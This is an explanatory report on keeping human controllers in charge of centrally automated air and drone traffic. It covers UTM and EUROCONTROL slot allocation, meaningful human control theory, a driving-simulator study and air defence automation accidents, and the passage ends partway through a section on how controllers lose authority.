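# Keeping human controllers in charge of centrally automated air and drone traffic

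## Central traffic planning for aircraft and drones, and the people who work with it

Air traffic control keeps aircraft safely apart and traffic moving. Licensed controllers watch the aircraft in one piece of airspace and give pilots instructions, mostly by radio. Since about 2013, engineers, regulators and drone companies have been building a second service alongside it for drones, known as uncrewed aircraft system traffic management (UTM). UTM services authorise, coordinate and monitor drone flights, mostly by software. The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes American UTM as a system in which drone operators and their service providers coordinate flights below 400 feet, under rules from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA regulates US aviation and also runs US air traffic control. The European Union's form of UTM is called U-space.

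In a central system, which can serve either aircraft or drones, one planner computes a traffic plan for many flights, and local staff and operators must follow it. *Towards the Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Traffic Management Systems (UTMs)* (2024) calls UTM from a single supplier "monolithic". In a federated system, several service providers exchange plans under common rules, and none plans for everyone. The United States has a central planner for its airline traffic and is building a federated system for its drones.

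### An airliner, from flight plan to landing

Air traffic controllers already carry out parts of plans that other people made. For a scheduled flight between two American cities, the airline files a flight plan with the route, cruising height and departure time. The first people to act on it are flow managers, who work in the control centres and a national command centre and never speak to the pilot. They compare the number of flights due in each part of the airspace with the number that the controllers there can handle, and they can delay some flights if too many are due. *Internet of Drones* (2016), which examines the American system as a possible model for drone traffic, describes how controllers receive these delays and so know how long to keep each aircraft in their own airspace.

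A tower controller clears the aircraft to taxi and take off, and a terminal controller handles the climb. Each control centre divides its airspace into blocks called sectors (a US centre has 20 to 80), and as the flight crosses them, one controller hands it to the next at every boundary. *Enabling Large-scale Beyond Visual Line of Sight Small Drone Operations*, by the NASA researcher Parimal Kopardekar, describes the work inside a sector. One to three controllers manage it, and only they know where all its aircraft are and what constraints apply there. They look for conflicts, which are pairs of aircraft on course to pass too close, and resolve them with a turn, a climb or a change of speed. The minimum distance en route is 5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. A pilot who wants to change course or height must ask first, which Kopardekar calls "management by permission".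 Near the destination, a terminal controller and then a tower controller bring the aircraft down.

Flow managers reduce congestion, but they do not make flight plans free of conflicts. Two airliners may well take off on routes that cross at the same height and time, and a controller then has to keep them apart in the air. Strategic deconfliction means removing conflicts between flight plans before take-off, while tactical deconfliction means keeping aircraft apart in flight. For airliners, a human controller does most of the tactical deconfliction, with an on-board warning system as a last resort.

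### A delivery drone, from order to landing

The FAA's *Final Programmatic Environmental Assessment, Finding of No Significant Impact* (2026), which covers drone package delivery nationwide, divides a delivery flight into five phases. People do little in most of these phases.

Before take-off, the operator's planning software draws a route that avoids geofences, which are digitally defined volumes of airspace that drones must stay out of (or, in some uses, stay within). Many of the limits behind them are simple. Unless the FAA approves otherwise, for example, the drone may not fly over open-air crowds, or over schools during school hours. The software then sends the planned flight, with its times and positions, to the other operators in the area, and if two plans overlap, one of them changes automatically. This step has no real counterpart in an airliner's day. *Flytrex scales shared airspace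 framework for drone deliveries* (sUAS News, 2026), a press release from the drone delivery company Flytrex, describes this arrangement near Dallas, where Flytrex shares airspace with Wing, a competitor. The companies' staff do not talk to each other about individual flights. In U-space, a flight authorisation service makes the same check, called strategic deconfliction, when it approves the flight plan (Schuchardt, Devta and Volkert, 2023, *Integrating Vertidrome Management Tasks into U-space*).

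Before launch, a human pilot in command must still read the official notices about other activity in the area, have the operator contact anyone else flying there, and know the alternate landing places in case the drone cannot finish its trip. A ground crew loads the package, and the drone then flies a pre-programmed route. It climbs straight up, checks its systems, and cruises at 30 to 60 knots, typically between 150 and 375 feet above the ground. At the customer's address it descends, usually lowers the package on a tether, and climbs again, all within 30 to 90 seconds. It returns by much the same route and lands.

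Tactical deconfliction is the least settled part. U-space plans include alerts to pilots and service providers when two aircraft seem likely to meet, and collision-avoidance software on board. GAO's *Transforming Aviation* (2026) describes one American company's operations centre, where staff watch the position signals that many crewed aircraft broadcast and direct the company's drones away from those aircraft. Some other drones manoeuvre by themselves. Air traffic controllers normally have no role in this, because the FAA does not provide its traffic services in the low airspace for which it intends UTM. Airports are an exception, because drones and airliners near them need to use the same airspace.

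The two flights differ most in when decisions are made. People will amend the airliner's plan during the flight, while software has already cleared the drone's plan of known conflicts before it departs. A person who wants to change the drone's plan has to do so either very early or in the few minutes before the drone lands.

### Why the controller's method does not stretch to drones

Kopardekar argues that controllers who also had to handle drones would reach their workload limit almost at once. In US en-route airspace, each sector has a threshold called the Monitor Alert Parameter, which he puts at 18 aircraft, plus or minus three. He treats it as a maximum, but the FAA's *Section 9. Monitor Alert Parameter* defines it more loosely, as a trigger for warning controllers, their supervisors and the traffic management unit that the sector may stop working efficiently. On either reading, about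 15 to 20 aircraft is the upper end of what a sector team should handle at once.

Compare a single drone hub. The FAA's environmental assessment allows for up to 1,150 deliveries a day from one site. Suppose they spread evenly over the fifteen hours, from 7 a.m. to 10 p.m., in which the FAA expects most of them. That makes about 77 departures an hour. A multicopter's round trip takes 10 to 40 minutes, so somewhere between 13 and 51 drones from this one hub would be in the air at any moment, and operators typically plan numerous hubs for a city. Crewed traffic over the whole United States, by Kopardekar's figure, peaks at about 7,000 aircraft at a time. Between 140 and 550 such hubs would match it. (The 1,150 is a planning ceiling that the FAA derived from noise limits, and no hub need ever reach it.)

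The other problem is that drones have to pass much closer together than airliners do if they are to be useful. In Wylie, outside Dallas, Wing operates a site 1.36 miles from the centre of Flytrex's delivery area. Under the airliners' rule of 5 nautical miles, the two companies could hardly ever fly at the same time, and the layer of air they share is far too thin for 1,000 feet of vertical spacing. But closer passes leave less time to react. Two drones approaching head-on at 60 knots each close a nautical mile in half a minute. In that time, a controller would have to see the problem, choose a manoeuvre and get the instruction to whoever can carry it out.

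Counting aircraft probably understates the difficulty, too. Kopardekar and colleagues replayed 72 half-hour samples of real traffic to controllers and supervisors from four US centres and collected 6,480 ratings of how demanding it was. In the best case, the number of aircraft alone explained 63% of the variation in ratings, while a model built on 52 measures of complexity explained 84%; in the worst case, the figures were 13% and 32%. A few aircraft that climb, descend and converge can be harder to manage than eighteen in a line on one route. Every delivery drone climbs twice and descends twice within the hour, and its route depends on who ordered what, so drone traffic looks more like the harder case. Nobody in the study rated drone traffic, though, so this is an inference from airliners.

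Kopardekar concludes that drones need "management by exception", in which operators share their plans digitally and fly without asking permission, with intervention only when something goes wrong. He has worked on the UTM idea since it began, so he is not a neutral source. But the FAA's *Models to determine Airspace Capacity* shares his premise, naming controller workload as the key driver of capacity wherever traffic is dense or complex.

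Some researchers go further and doubt that central planning can work for drones at all. *Internet of Drones* argues that once thousands of drones share limited airspace, no single body could predict the load and assign the flights as the American command centre does, and that the drones must keep themselves apart. *Decentralized traffic management of autonomous drones* (2023) takes up that idea and demonstrates large numbers of autonomous vehicles resolving conflicts among themselves. The claim in *Internet of Drones* is now ten years old and concerns one command centre's method, so it does not rule out every central planner that might be built today. All sides of the debate assume that humans will not separate the drones one by one.

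### The people who remain

The controller and the flow manager have appeared already. Drone traffic adds two roles, and neither has a fixed job description yet.

The drone traffic manager is the person who supervises an automated drone traffic system for a city or region. In American UTM, it is hard to identify anyone in this role. When the FAA (2024) first authorised several companies to share airspace near Dallas, it said that "the industry manages the airspace" while the agency oversees safety. European researchers have defined the role in more detail, at least for a small area. Schuchardt and her colleagues at the German Aerospace Center built a prototype system that schedules air taxis at a landing site under the supervision of a human operator. The operator sets limits such as the highest acceptable wind speed, and can adjust how readily the system raises alerts, within a prescribed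 range. The operator can also block a landing pad, reclassify a hazard or make a decision when the automation fails to. The design explicitly gives the operator the right to overrule the automation, which not every design does. The team demonstrated the software with small multicopters in place of air taxis, so it is still untested in heavy traffic over a real city.

The remote pilot is responsible for the drone. With more automation, the pilot becomes a fleet supervisor, who watches several aircraft and steers none of them. *UTM will change the dynamic between pilots and controllers* (Beechener, 2021) reports on a 2021 webinar of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations body for aviation, where the consultant Nancy Graham forecast one person supervising 30 or 40 aircraft at very high altitude, in thin traffic far above the airliners. Researchers have moved more cautiously.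 Aerospace America describes NASA tests in which five drones flew at once but each supervisor monitored only one of them; the researchers tried several aircraft per person in simulation.

Suppliers want controllers to have a small role. In the magazine of CANSO, the trade association of air traffic service providers, the head of the UTM company Unifly recommends approving drone flights automatically, with minimal controller involvement, wherever the risk to other aircraft is low. But at the 2021 webinar, Donovan, an executive at the aerospace company Thales, asked how anyone would know that nothing unintended was happening if no pilot or controller looked at the solutions.

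### How much traffic there is in 2026

Flytrex claims in the headline of its June 2026 release that there are nearly 10,000 flights a month in airspace it shares with other operators. The only dated count in the release is about 8,000 deliveries by Flytrex and Wing together at two sites over January and February, an average of 4,000 a month. Daily flights more than tripled between those two months, so 10,000 a month by June is quite possible, but the release gives no monthly figures to check this against. Flytrex also reports "zero airspace conflicts" and says that the system deconflicted every planned flight. This appears to describe the flight plans rather than how close the drones came to one another in the air.

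Official figures don't directly measure what Flytrex claims. Unmanned Airspace's *Inspector General says FAA could improve BVLOS programme goals and data* reports that the US Department of Transportation's inspector general found 48,383 flights beyond the pilot's line of sight in the first phase of an FAA trial programme that ran from October 2020 to 2024. That is roughly 1,000 a month for one programme, which did not require the flights to share airspace. GAO reports that the FAA had approved over 1,000 waivers for flights beyond line of sight by December 2025. The most that any operator has proposed for one hub is 1,000 deliveries a day, or some 30,000 a month. The Flytrex claim is therefore well within what the regulator has considered, but none of these figures confirms it.

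Even at face value, ten thousand flights a month is a small number. It is about 330 a day, compared with some 84,000 crewed flights a day in the United States in 2023. People are designing these systems for dense city traffic that does not exist yet, and the evidence about supervising such traffic comes mostly from simulations and crewed aviation. The law is not ready for such traffic either. Delivery companies fly under air-carrier rules written for crewed aircraft, with exemptions. A general rule for flights beyond line of sight, Part 108, has been under White House review since July, and AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* gives 7 December 2026 as the FAA's deadline for issuing it. The FAA estimates that deliveries under the new rule may start one to two years after that.

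The FAA's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report* (2026) says that automation in aviation aims to "reduce reliance on individual decisions and actions". This puts controllers' authority and skill at risk. Controllers lose authority when they must follow a plan made elsewhere and have no recognised right, or no practical means, to change it. They can also lose the ability to judge a plan, or to keep traffic apart without one, if the system does the planning for too long.

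## What it takes for human control to be meaningful

A controller may still approve plans that they can no longer judge or change. Campaigners, diplomats and philosophers have argued since 2013 about whether a person in this position controls anything. They were discussing weapons, but much of what they worked out applies to air and drone traffic.

### From weapons to two conditions

The non-governmental organisation Article 36 coined the term "meaningful human control" in a 2013 paper on British policy towards autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) reports that the term had become a central theme of United Nations talks on such weapons by the following year. The word "meaningful" ruled out control in name only. In a later paper, quoted in *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), Article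 36 argued that someone who presses "fire" because a computer indicates it, without understanding the situation, does not control the weapon in any substantive sense.

In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven of Delft University of Technology proposed a theory of meaningful human control. They based it on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of moral responsibility, in which people are responsible for an action when it comes from a way of deciding that responds to reasons and is their own. A driver who brakes for a child, and would have driven on if the road were clear, meets that standard, but a driver whose foot jerks during a seizure does not. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) explains the two conditions, tracking and tracing, that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven drew up for machines.

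Tracking requires the system's behaviour to change when the relevant human reasons change. If an air ambulance needs to cross a delivery corridor, a system that tracks its controllers' reasons moves the drones. The relevant reasons may also come from people who don't work at the console. Calvert distinguishes proximal reasons, such as a controller's wish to get this helicopter through now, from distal ones, such as a regulator's wish to keep drones away from schools.

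The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or running the system to understand what it can and cannot do, be able to act on it, and recognise that others may hold them responsible for what it does. Several people can share this role.

A system can meet one condition and fail the other. If software handled every emergency sensibly but nobody in the organisation could explain how, it would satisfy tracking but fail tracing. Tracking would fail if the software took no account of helicopters, even if an expert supervisor were fully prepared to answer for the system.

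### Four questions to ask of a traffic system

In practice, meaningful control depends largely on whether the person in charge has the information, time, skill and authority to change the outcome. They need to see what the system is about to do and why, with enough time to reach a judgement and act before the plan takes effect. They need the skill to tell a good plan from a bad one and to come up with a better one. They also need the recognised right to change the plan, and controls that actually change it. These four requirements summarise the two conditions and can be used as a quick check. An arrangement fails the check if any one of them is missing, because extra time, for example, doesn't help someone who cannot see what the system is doing.

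Calvert, a transport researcher at Delft, draws on work on weapons, automated driving and healthcare to propose a fuller set of nine operational principles, including tracking and tracing. The four questions mostly fall under tracing, which he says requires people with knowledge, capability and the ability to act. They also overlap with his principle of joint control, under which it must be clear what the operator does and what the machine does.

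The other six principles cover things that four questions about one person at a console miss. Calvert wants designers to map the whole system, including the regulator, and to distinguish people close to operations from those further away. He wants them to involve everyone with a stake in the system, evaluate it both during design and in use, and then improve it through new rules, new software or operators' growing experience. He also adds redundancy, meaning a backup for when the person or the machine fails, which he says the theory had lacked. For a drone traffic system, applying these principles means examining the role of whoever decided how many seconds the supervisor gets, as well as the supervisor's own role. The principles set no numbers, and Calvert had not tested them on a working system. The paper was still under review when he released it.

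### An approval that changes nothing

Suppose a drone traffic manager supervises the low airspace over a city. The software proposes moving fourteen drones from a corridor along the river to one over a residential district. A box appears on her screen with the new routes, buttons to approve or refuse, and a ten-second countdown. It gives no reason for the change and no alternative route. She presses "approve" with four seconds left, and the system logs the change as a human decision.

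The controller has too little information. The software may be rerouting the drones because of a gust of wind, a closed landing pad or a faulty sensor, and each would call for a different response. She also has too little time. Ten seconds may be enough to check a reason shown on the screen, but hardly enough to work out one that isn't. She may be highly skilled, but the set-up gives her no way to use her skill, and years of such approvals might erode it. She has the authority to refuse, but refusing would leave fourteen drones on routes that the software has just rejected, and she has no means of giving them other routes.

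Tracking therefore fails with respect to her own reasons. If she knows that a street festival is about to start under the new corridor, she cannot make the plan account for it. The software may still respond to other people's reasons, such as the spacing rules its designers built in, and the reroute may well be the right one. Tracing also fails for her, because she could not explain the decision logged under her name. It could still succeed for an engineer who understands the rerouting software, or for the executive who chose the ten-second limit, if either accepted responsibility for the results. But then that person would have control, not the controller who approved the reroute.

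A longer countdown would not fix this by itself. She would also need a stated reason for the reroute, at least one workable alternative, and something safe for the drones to do while she decides. If the reroute goes ahead without her approval when the countdown runs out, she has only a time-limited veto. Bode and Watts make the same distinction between approval and veto for weapons, on a five-level scale based on the work of the roboticist Noel Sharkey. In their view, a rule that a human must approve each attack can become a time-limited veto once the system runs at machine speed.

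### Measuring control in a driving simulator

Earlier assessments of meaningful control over automated cars relied on crash reports and interviews. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) instead put 24 people through simulated drives and recorded both what they did and how it felt. The participants, aged 23 to 36 and from the student and research community at Delft, wore a virtual-reality headset and held a steering wheel that could push back. The car kept to 50 km/h on a two-lane rural road and had to overtake slower traffic while other vehicles approached. Software helped to steer, but once in every automated run the car headed for a motorcyclist without warning, as if it had not detected the rider, and only the participant could prevent the crash.

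Each participant drove one run by hand and eight with automation, four under shared control and four under traded control. Under shared control, the driver and the software could both turn the wheel at the same time, and the driver felt the software's force. Under traded control, only one of them steered at a time. A light push from the driver switched the software off, and it came back gradually once the driver had eased off for more than a second.

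The questionnaire grew out of four properties that Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues had earlier derived from tracking and tracing:

- The system has clear limits, moral ones included, on where and how it may operate, and something keeps it inside them.
- The human and the machine have compatible pictures of the situation.
- The human has enough ability and authority to control the outcome.
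- Each action leads back to a person who is aware of being responsible.

After every automated run, participants rated from 1 to 10 whether they had sufficient control, whether they and the car understood each other, whether they were working towards the same goal, and whether they felt responsible. Two more questions covered safety and trust. No question covered the system's limits, which were the same in both arrangements. The simulator recorded the drivers' behaviour, including how fast they reacted to the failure, how hard they and the software pushed against each other, how often they took over, and how close, in seconds, they came to hitting the motorcyclist.

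The two arrangements differed as predicted on four of eight behavioural measures. Under shared control, drivers reacted sooner, took over more often, used less peak force and kept a larger margin from the motorcyclist. They also rated shared control higher for control, understanding and working together, though George and colleagues treat that comparison as exploratory.

The attempt to link drivers' behaviour to their feelings was much less successful, with the data confirming only one of fifteen predicted links. The more forcefully the driver and the software steered against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood them. The car was only following a pre-recorded path, but a wheel that rarely resisted was enough to give the impression of understanding. Contrary to another prediction, drivers reported more control when they reacted later to the failure, possibly because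 a late rescue takes a bigger movement and so feels more like doing something. Drivers also rated their own responsibility fairly high in both arrangements, apparently because the researchers had told them at the start that they must intervene.

With only 24 rather similar participants, the study could easily have missed real links, so the thirteen that showed no clear effect prove little. The backward result is still a useful warning that people can report being in control when their behaviour suggests otherwise. A traffic authority that relied on questionnaires alone could approve a system because its supervisors liked it.

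The method would also work for traffic supervision. Researchers could hide a fault in a simulated plan, such as a reroute that crosses the path of a helicopter the software has missed. They could record whether supervisors notice, how long they take, whether their correction reaches the drones and how close the aircraft come to each other. Comparing these records with supervisors' answers to a questionnaire would show where they feel more in control than they are.

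The numbers from the driving study would not apply to drone traffic. A driver watches one car, can see the road and can take over with a push of the hand, so every participant had information and authority that a drone traffic manager may lack. Each run also lasted under two minutes and always contained a failure, while a traffic supervisor might wait months for one.

### How air defence crews lost control by degrees

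Air defence systems offer a longer record of how human supervision can change. They use radar and computers to find hostile aircraft and missiles, and usually destroy them with guns or missiles. In the Second World War, naval gunners still followed enemy planes by hand while a computing gunsight corrected their aim. As aircraft and missiles became faster, operators had less time to respond, and successive upgrades automated more of the work. Bode and Watts catalogued 28 systems that at least sixty states have operated. Several of the short-range systems reportedly take about six seconds from detecting a target to engaging it when they run automatically. Bode and Watts argue that operators moved in small steps from active control to passive supervision, without anyone ever openly deciding that this was acceptable.

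Their best evidence concerns the Patriot, an American missile system. Once the crew has set it to "ready" in automatic mode, it can fire without further human action, and the crew has a few seconds to stop it. Between the Gulf wars of 1991 and 2003, the US Army came to trust this mode so much that it gave crews less training and assigned them less experienced people. In two of their eleven engagements in the 2003 war, Patriots shot down a British Tornado and an American F-18, killing three airmen.

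The Patriot had classified the Tornado as an enemy missile, and the officer who decided to fire was a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training. The Army already knew that the classification was not fully reliable, but it had treated this as a software problem with a fix on the way and had not made the weakness clear to the crews. The lieutenant had the authority to hold fire, but she had little time, misleading information and not much training.

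New rules of engagement then required crews to get specific authorisation from an Air Force authority before firing. This restored a human decision, but John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory with long experience of the Patriot, says it took the system "out of the fight", because ballistic missiles leave too little time to ask for authorisation.

Bode and Watts also examine three airliners that air defence crews shot down, but these cases support their argument less well. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* destroyed an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Its crew had about four minutes and made the decision themselves, believing the aircraft was descending towards them when it was climbing. The ship's combat system, Aegis, had automatically changed the airliner's track number, and the old number now belonged to a US Navy jet that was coming in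 to land. A nearby frigate without Aegis had the same radar data and held fire. The Pentagon concluded that Aegis had performed as designed and that stress had probably contributed. This looks more like a failure of information than a loss of control to automation. For the Malaysian airliner shot down over Ukraine in 2014 and the Ukrainian one over Tehran in 2020, it isn't clear how much the launchers were doing automatically, and Bode and Watts themselves think the Tehran crew was probably in manual mode.

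*Meaning-less Human Control* is advocacy as well as research. A centre at the University of Southern Denmark published it with the campaign group Drone Wars UK, and in it Bode and Watts call for new international law on autonomous weapons. Their catalogue relies on open sources, including manufacturers' marketing, and they describe the entries as indicative. A system that can run automatically may not do so in service. They also chose disasters to study, so their work doesn't show how often an operator stopped a wrong shot. The Patriot account is better supported, because much of it comes from Hawley and official inquiries.

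City drone traffic has no enemy, its operators share their plans, and many of its aircraft can hover while a person thinks, so the six-second limit does not apply. But its supervisors might still get into trouble the way the Patriot crews did. After automation performs well for years, the organisation cuts training because it seems unnecessary, which leaves the supervisor unprepared for the first serious error.

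### Whether the idea is too vague to design by

Article 36 deliberately left the term "meaningful human control" open. Richard Moyes, its managing director, has described it as a way of making room for discussion and negotiation. This openness helps diplomats more than engineers, who can't tell from the term whether ten seconds is enough time for a controller to respond, or thirty. Liu and Xu note that no definition has been generally accepted, and that the United States has criticised the term as subjective and ambiguous. By Calvert's account, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre objected as early as 2015 that people kept using the term without agreeing on what it meant or having a clear way to apply it.

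M. L. Cummings, writing about weapons in 2019, would rather certify machines for the tasks at which they outperform people than insist on human control, because people make mistakes when they work with automation. Calvert replies that certification is itself a form of human control, which the certifier exercises from a distance. He considers this breadth a strength of the concept, but it makes the concept even vaguer. If a regulator's certificate counts, a traffic system with nobody at the console could pass as being under meaningful human control. Bode and Watts, also discussing weapons, hold nearly the opposite view, that what the operator can do at the moment of use is decisive and limits set at the design stage should not outweigh it. This narrower reading is the useful one for controllers, because they fear losing their say over the traffic in front of them.

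People can test these conditions, which is the better answer to the charge that they are vague. The driving study tested parts of three of the four properties. A traffic authority could ask supervisors why the system has just moved a group of drones, and compare their answers with the real cause. It could measure how long they need to reach a sound decision, and compare that with the time the system allows. It could plant faults to test their skill. To test their authority, it could have them refuse a plan and see whether the drones then do anything different. These tests would show, before any drones took off, that the ten-second approval fails on information and authority.

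A regulator still has to choose the pass marks, and neither the philosophy nor the driving data can settle them. Whether supervisors should catch nine in ten planted faults or ninety-nine in a hundred, for example, depends on what happens when they miss one.

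## How a binding central plan takes decisions away from controllers

Controllers in Europe already carry out part of a plan that a central computer makes. EUROCONTROL, the intergovernmental organisation that coordinates European air traffic, runs the Network Manager, a unit in Brussels that covers more than 40 countries. Its software, which some controllers call "The Computer in Brussels", gives each flight a departure slot when too many are heading for the same airport or piece of airspace. A slot is a calculated take-off time with a few minutes' tolerance on either side, and some flights have to wait on the ground for theirs.

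The slots are binding. *Commission Regulation (EU) No 255/2010* (2010) requires the tower at the departure airport to include the slot in the aircraft's clearance and ensure that the flight keeps to it.

### From a capacity limit to a take-off time

A flow restriction starts with a local decision. EU law requires air traffic units to tell the Network Manager how much traffic their sectors and airports can take. If forecast traffic exceeds that limit, the local flow manager and the Network Manager's staff in Brussels look for alternatives, such as splitting a sector between more controllers or rerouting some flights. If they find none, the flow manager can ask for a restriction, which limits the number of flights per hour at a given place for a set period.

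The *ATFCM Operations Manual* (Pierre, 2025), the rulebook for flow managers and the Network Manager's staff, gives the local flow manager the final decision on whether to impose, change or cancel a restriction, even if the Network Manager does not agree. The Network Manager decides on measures that affect several centres at once, such as a large reroute.

Software then decides which flights wait. It divides the period into slots, so a limit of 28 flights an hour for four hours produces 112 slots about two minutes apart. Filing a flight plan counts as requesting a slot, so airlines do not apply separately. The software gives each flight a provisional slot based on the order in which the flights would reach the restricted place, and rearranges the list as new flight plans arrive. If two flights compete for one slot, the one with the higher "priority factor" gets it. Pierre's description of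 the process does not include a formula for this factor.

Two hours before the aircraft is due to leave its stand, the software sends the take-off time to the airline and the tower. The aircraft may take off between five minutes before that time and ten minutes after it. The software keeps checking every minute whether it can offer an earlier time.

A restriction does not delay aircraft that are already in the air when the staff in Brussels create it, or those coming from beyond Europe and the participating neighbouring countries. The delay therefore falls on flights still on the ground within that area.

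### Three flights and two-minute slots

Suppose a sector accepts 30 flights an hour from 10:00, so the slots are two minutes apart. Flights A and B are both due to enter at 10:00, and flight C is due at 10:01. The software has to break the tie, and it gives A the 10:00 slot.

| Flight | Planned entry | Slot | Delay | Delay if B and C changed places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10:00 | 10:00 | 0 min | 0 min |
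| B | 10:00 | 10:02 | 2 min | 4 min |
| C | 10:01 | 10:04 | 3 min | 1 min |
| Total | | | 5 min | 5 min |

(The real system is a little more complicated. At this rate, for example, it normally keeps two of the 30 slots for flights whose plans change late.)

The tower needs a take-off time, so the software works backwards from the slot. Say B needs 12 minutes to taxi and 40 minutes to fly to the sector. It was due to leave its stand at 09:08 and take off at 09:20. At 07:08, its tower receives a take-off time of 09:22, so B may take off between 09:17 and 09:32.

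That window is far wider than the gap between slots, and nobody would argue over two or three minutes. But delays add up when a sector stays overbooked. If 40 flights were due at even intervals during the hour, the last would enter 19.5 minutes late, and the order of entry would matter a good deal.

Even in the small example, the order is open to dispute. If B carries 50 people and C carries 200, the software's order delays passengers by a total of 700 minutes (2 × 50 plus 3 × 200). Swapping B and C would cut that to 400 minutes without changing the total delay to aircraft.

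No controller can make this trade alone. C's tower has no control over B, which may be at an airport in another country, and the sector controller handles both aircraft only after they have waited. The local flow manager can ask the Network Manager for a swap, but normally only if the same airline operates both flights. Two airlines can also agree on a swap, and during a critical event at an airport the flow manager may propose one between any airlines. The same restriction must be the main cause of delay for both flights, so a swap isn't allowed if, for instance, B has a longer delay because of a storm further along its route. The Network Manager's staff in Brussels carry out every swap. If a swap would cause trouble elsewhere, they refuse it unless all the affected flow managers agree.

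### What local staff can ask for

The tower decides when the aircraft takes off within the 15-minute window, but has to ask for any time outside it. If a baggage problem means that B cannot take off until 09:36, the tower can request an extension of up to ten minutes, normally once per flight. The Network Manager's staff then check that every restricted place on B's route still has room.

Some towers can send this request straight from their own system, and software handles it without anyone in Brussels needing to act. The software grants the ten minutes if it finds a free slot within the next twenty minutes and the new time causes no other conflict. Each airport can have three of these automatic extensions in any rolling hour. After that, the tower gets the next available take-off time.

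Getting an earlier slot is harder. Pierre notes that local flow managers cannot see which slots are free, so they may have to request one without knowing whether any is available. The online helpdesk automatically rejects requests for an earlier slot made more than an hour before the aircraft is due to leave its stand. When requests pile up, the duty manager in Brussels can also set a minimum delay, below which the software rejects every such request unless the aircraft is ready to go. This applies even to requests marked as concerning livestock or an airport closure. With a 20-minute minimum, for example, the software would reject a request for a flight carrying horses and facing a 15-minute delay without anyone reading it. The minimum is switched off by default.

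Local flow managers have one stronger tool. For a short peak, they can pick out the individual flights that make a sector difficult and say when each should enter, delaying each by no more than 20 minutes. The staff in Brussels apply these times unless neighbouring sectors cannot cope with the result. Decisions about particular aircraft can therefore still be local, but the flow manager makes them rather than the controllers who talk to the pilots.

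### The same steps for a drone

American drone pilots can get permission to fly in controlled airspace, such as the airspace around airports, through an automated service called the Low Altitude Authorization and Notification Capability. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Engineering Fair and Equitable Software Systems for Managing Low-Altitude Airspace Authorizations*, point out that the service mainly checks requests against airspace restrictions. It does not check the drone's condition, the pilot's record or the weather.

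They describe a fuller system that American UTM might use. The operator submits a request, and software assesses the pilot, drone, mission and conditions before granting or refusing permission. When they wrote, safety analysts still assessed such requests by hand. The automated version would decide all but the most complex cases.

An example from their paper shows what such a check could achieve. A six-rotor drone suffered interference, climbed without warning and nearly crashed, so its team grounded it for repairs. A few days later a different pilot flew it unrepaired, and it crashed. Software with access to the drone's history could have blocked the second flight, or at least required an explanation.

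Monitoring follows authorisation. Software compares the drone's reported position with the approved plan and raises an alert if the two diverge. The last step is replanning. Suppose an air ambulance needs to cross a busy delivery corridor, and a controller closes part of the low airspace to drones. Opening and closing airspace in this way is called dynamic airspace reconfiguration. In a centrally planned system, the software then works out which drones should wait, land, turn back or take another route, and changes the permissions of those still on the ground.

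Decisions are divided much as they are in Europe. The controller decides that the airspace must close, just as a flow manager decides that a sector can take only 30 flights an hour, and software then determines whose deliveries are late and which streets get the extra noise.

### Choosing the goal before the traffic arrives

Planning software needs an objective function, a formula that scores possible plans so the computer can look for the best one. Whoever writes the formula decides what counts as better, often years before anyone uses it.

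The European slot software is designed to minimise total delay. In the example above, the total is five minutes whether B or C goes first, so a second rule has to determine the order. The European Commission's regulation gives priority in order of planned entry, unless special circumstances call for a different rule that the parties have formally agreed and that benefits the network. That puts B ahead of C. A rule based on passenger numbers would put C first, and neither order is a technical mistake.

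Research on drone traffic often optimizes for profit. In *Optimizing and visualizing dynamic service performance for airspace users* (*Annals of Operations Research*, 2026), Cheaitou, Hamdan and colleagues designed a traffic system for Dubai whose grid of routes follows the city's roads. They built two mathematical models to "maximize profitability" and manage the traffic load, and tested the concept in simulation with the city's real maps and building heights.

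The Ukrainian news site 24tv.ua reports in *Як працюватиме інтелектуальна система управління повітряним простором?* that the drones must stay above main roads where buildings are taller than 72 metres, but may also cross rooftops elsewhere. The team compared four ways of searching for good plans and found that a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the more promising candidates, worked best on large problems. According to 24tv.ua, it earned logistics operators 9% more profit than the other methods and needed two-thirds less computing time. The system also spreads drones across the grid to prevent congestion and give operators equal access. The model does not yet handle changing weather or battery charging during operations.

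Profit is a reasonable measure for comparing algorithms, and the Dubai team is not alone in using it. *Data-driven Optimization for Drone Delivery Service Planning* (Paul, Levin and colleagues, 2024) also treats each customer request as generating profit if the planner accepts it. A delivery company might want to plan this way, but profit would be a more contentious goal for a system that rations a city's airspace.

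In an invented example, a corridor has room for two more drones and three are waiting. A parcel would earn its operator $6, a hot meal $4 and a blood sample $3. Software that maximises profit sends the parcel and the meal. If the designers count medical deliveries double, the blood sample scores 6 and the meal has to wait. A real city would probably put medical flights in a separate class, but someone would still have to define that class in advance. The controller would see only that the software had refused a request.

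Gohar and colleagues surveyed drone pilots, emergency responders and members of the public to find out what people would want such software to consider. The team defined three levels for each of four factors (the pilot, the drone, the conditions and the mission) and turned nine of the 81 possible combinations into short scenarios. In one, a pilot with few flying hours asks to film a school football match near a small airport, with strong winds forecast and a drone that has crashed before. Respondents had to approve or reject each flight.

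Respondents gave most weight to the characteristics of the flight and the surrounding conditions, but thought the abilities of the pilot and the drone should count too. Several disliked any AI-supported automation. The survey was exploratory and cannot show how fair a working system would be. Some of the opinions would also be awkward to put into practice. For example, a rule that favours experienced pilots may well prevent crashes, but it would make it harder for beginners to gain experience. The three groups surveyed did not include controllers, even though they would have to share airspace with whatever the software approved.

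### Three ways to lose authority

Under a binding central plan, a controller can lose the right to change the plan, the practical means to change it, or a say in its goals. Each loss would need a different remedy.

The right to change the plan comes from the rules. A tower controller could radio flight C and clear it for take-off before its window opens, and the aircraft would go, but the controller would be breaking the law.

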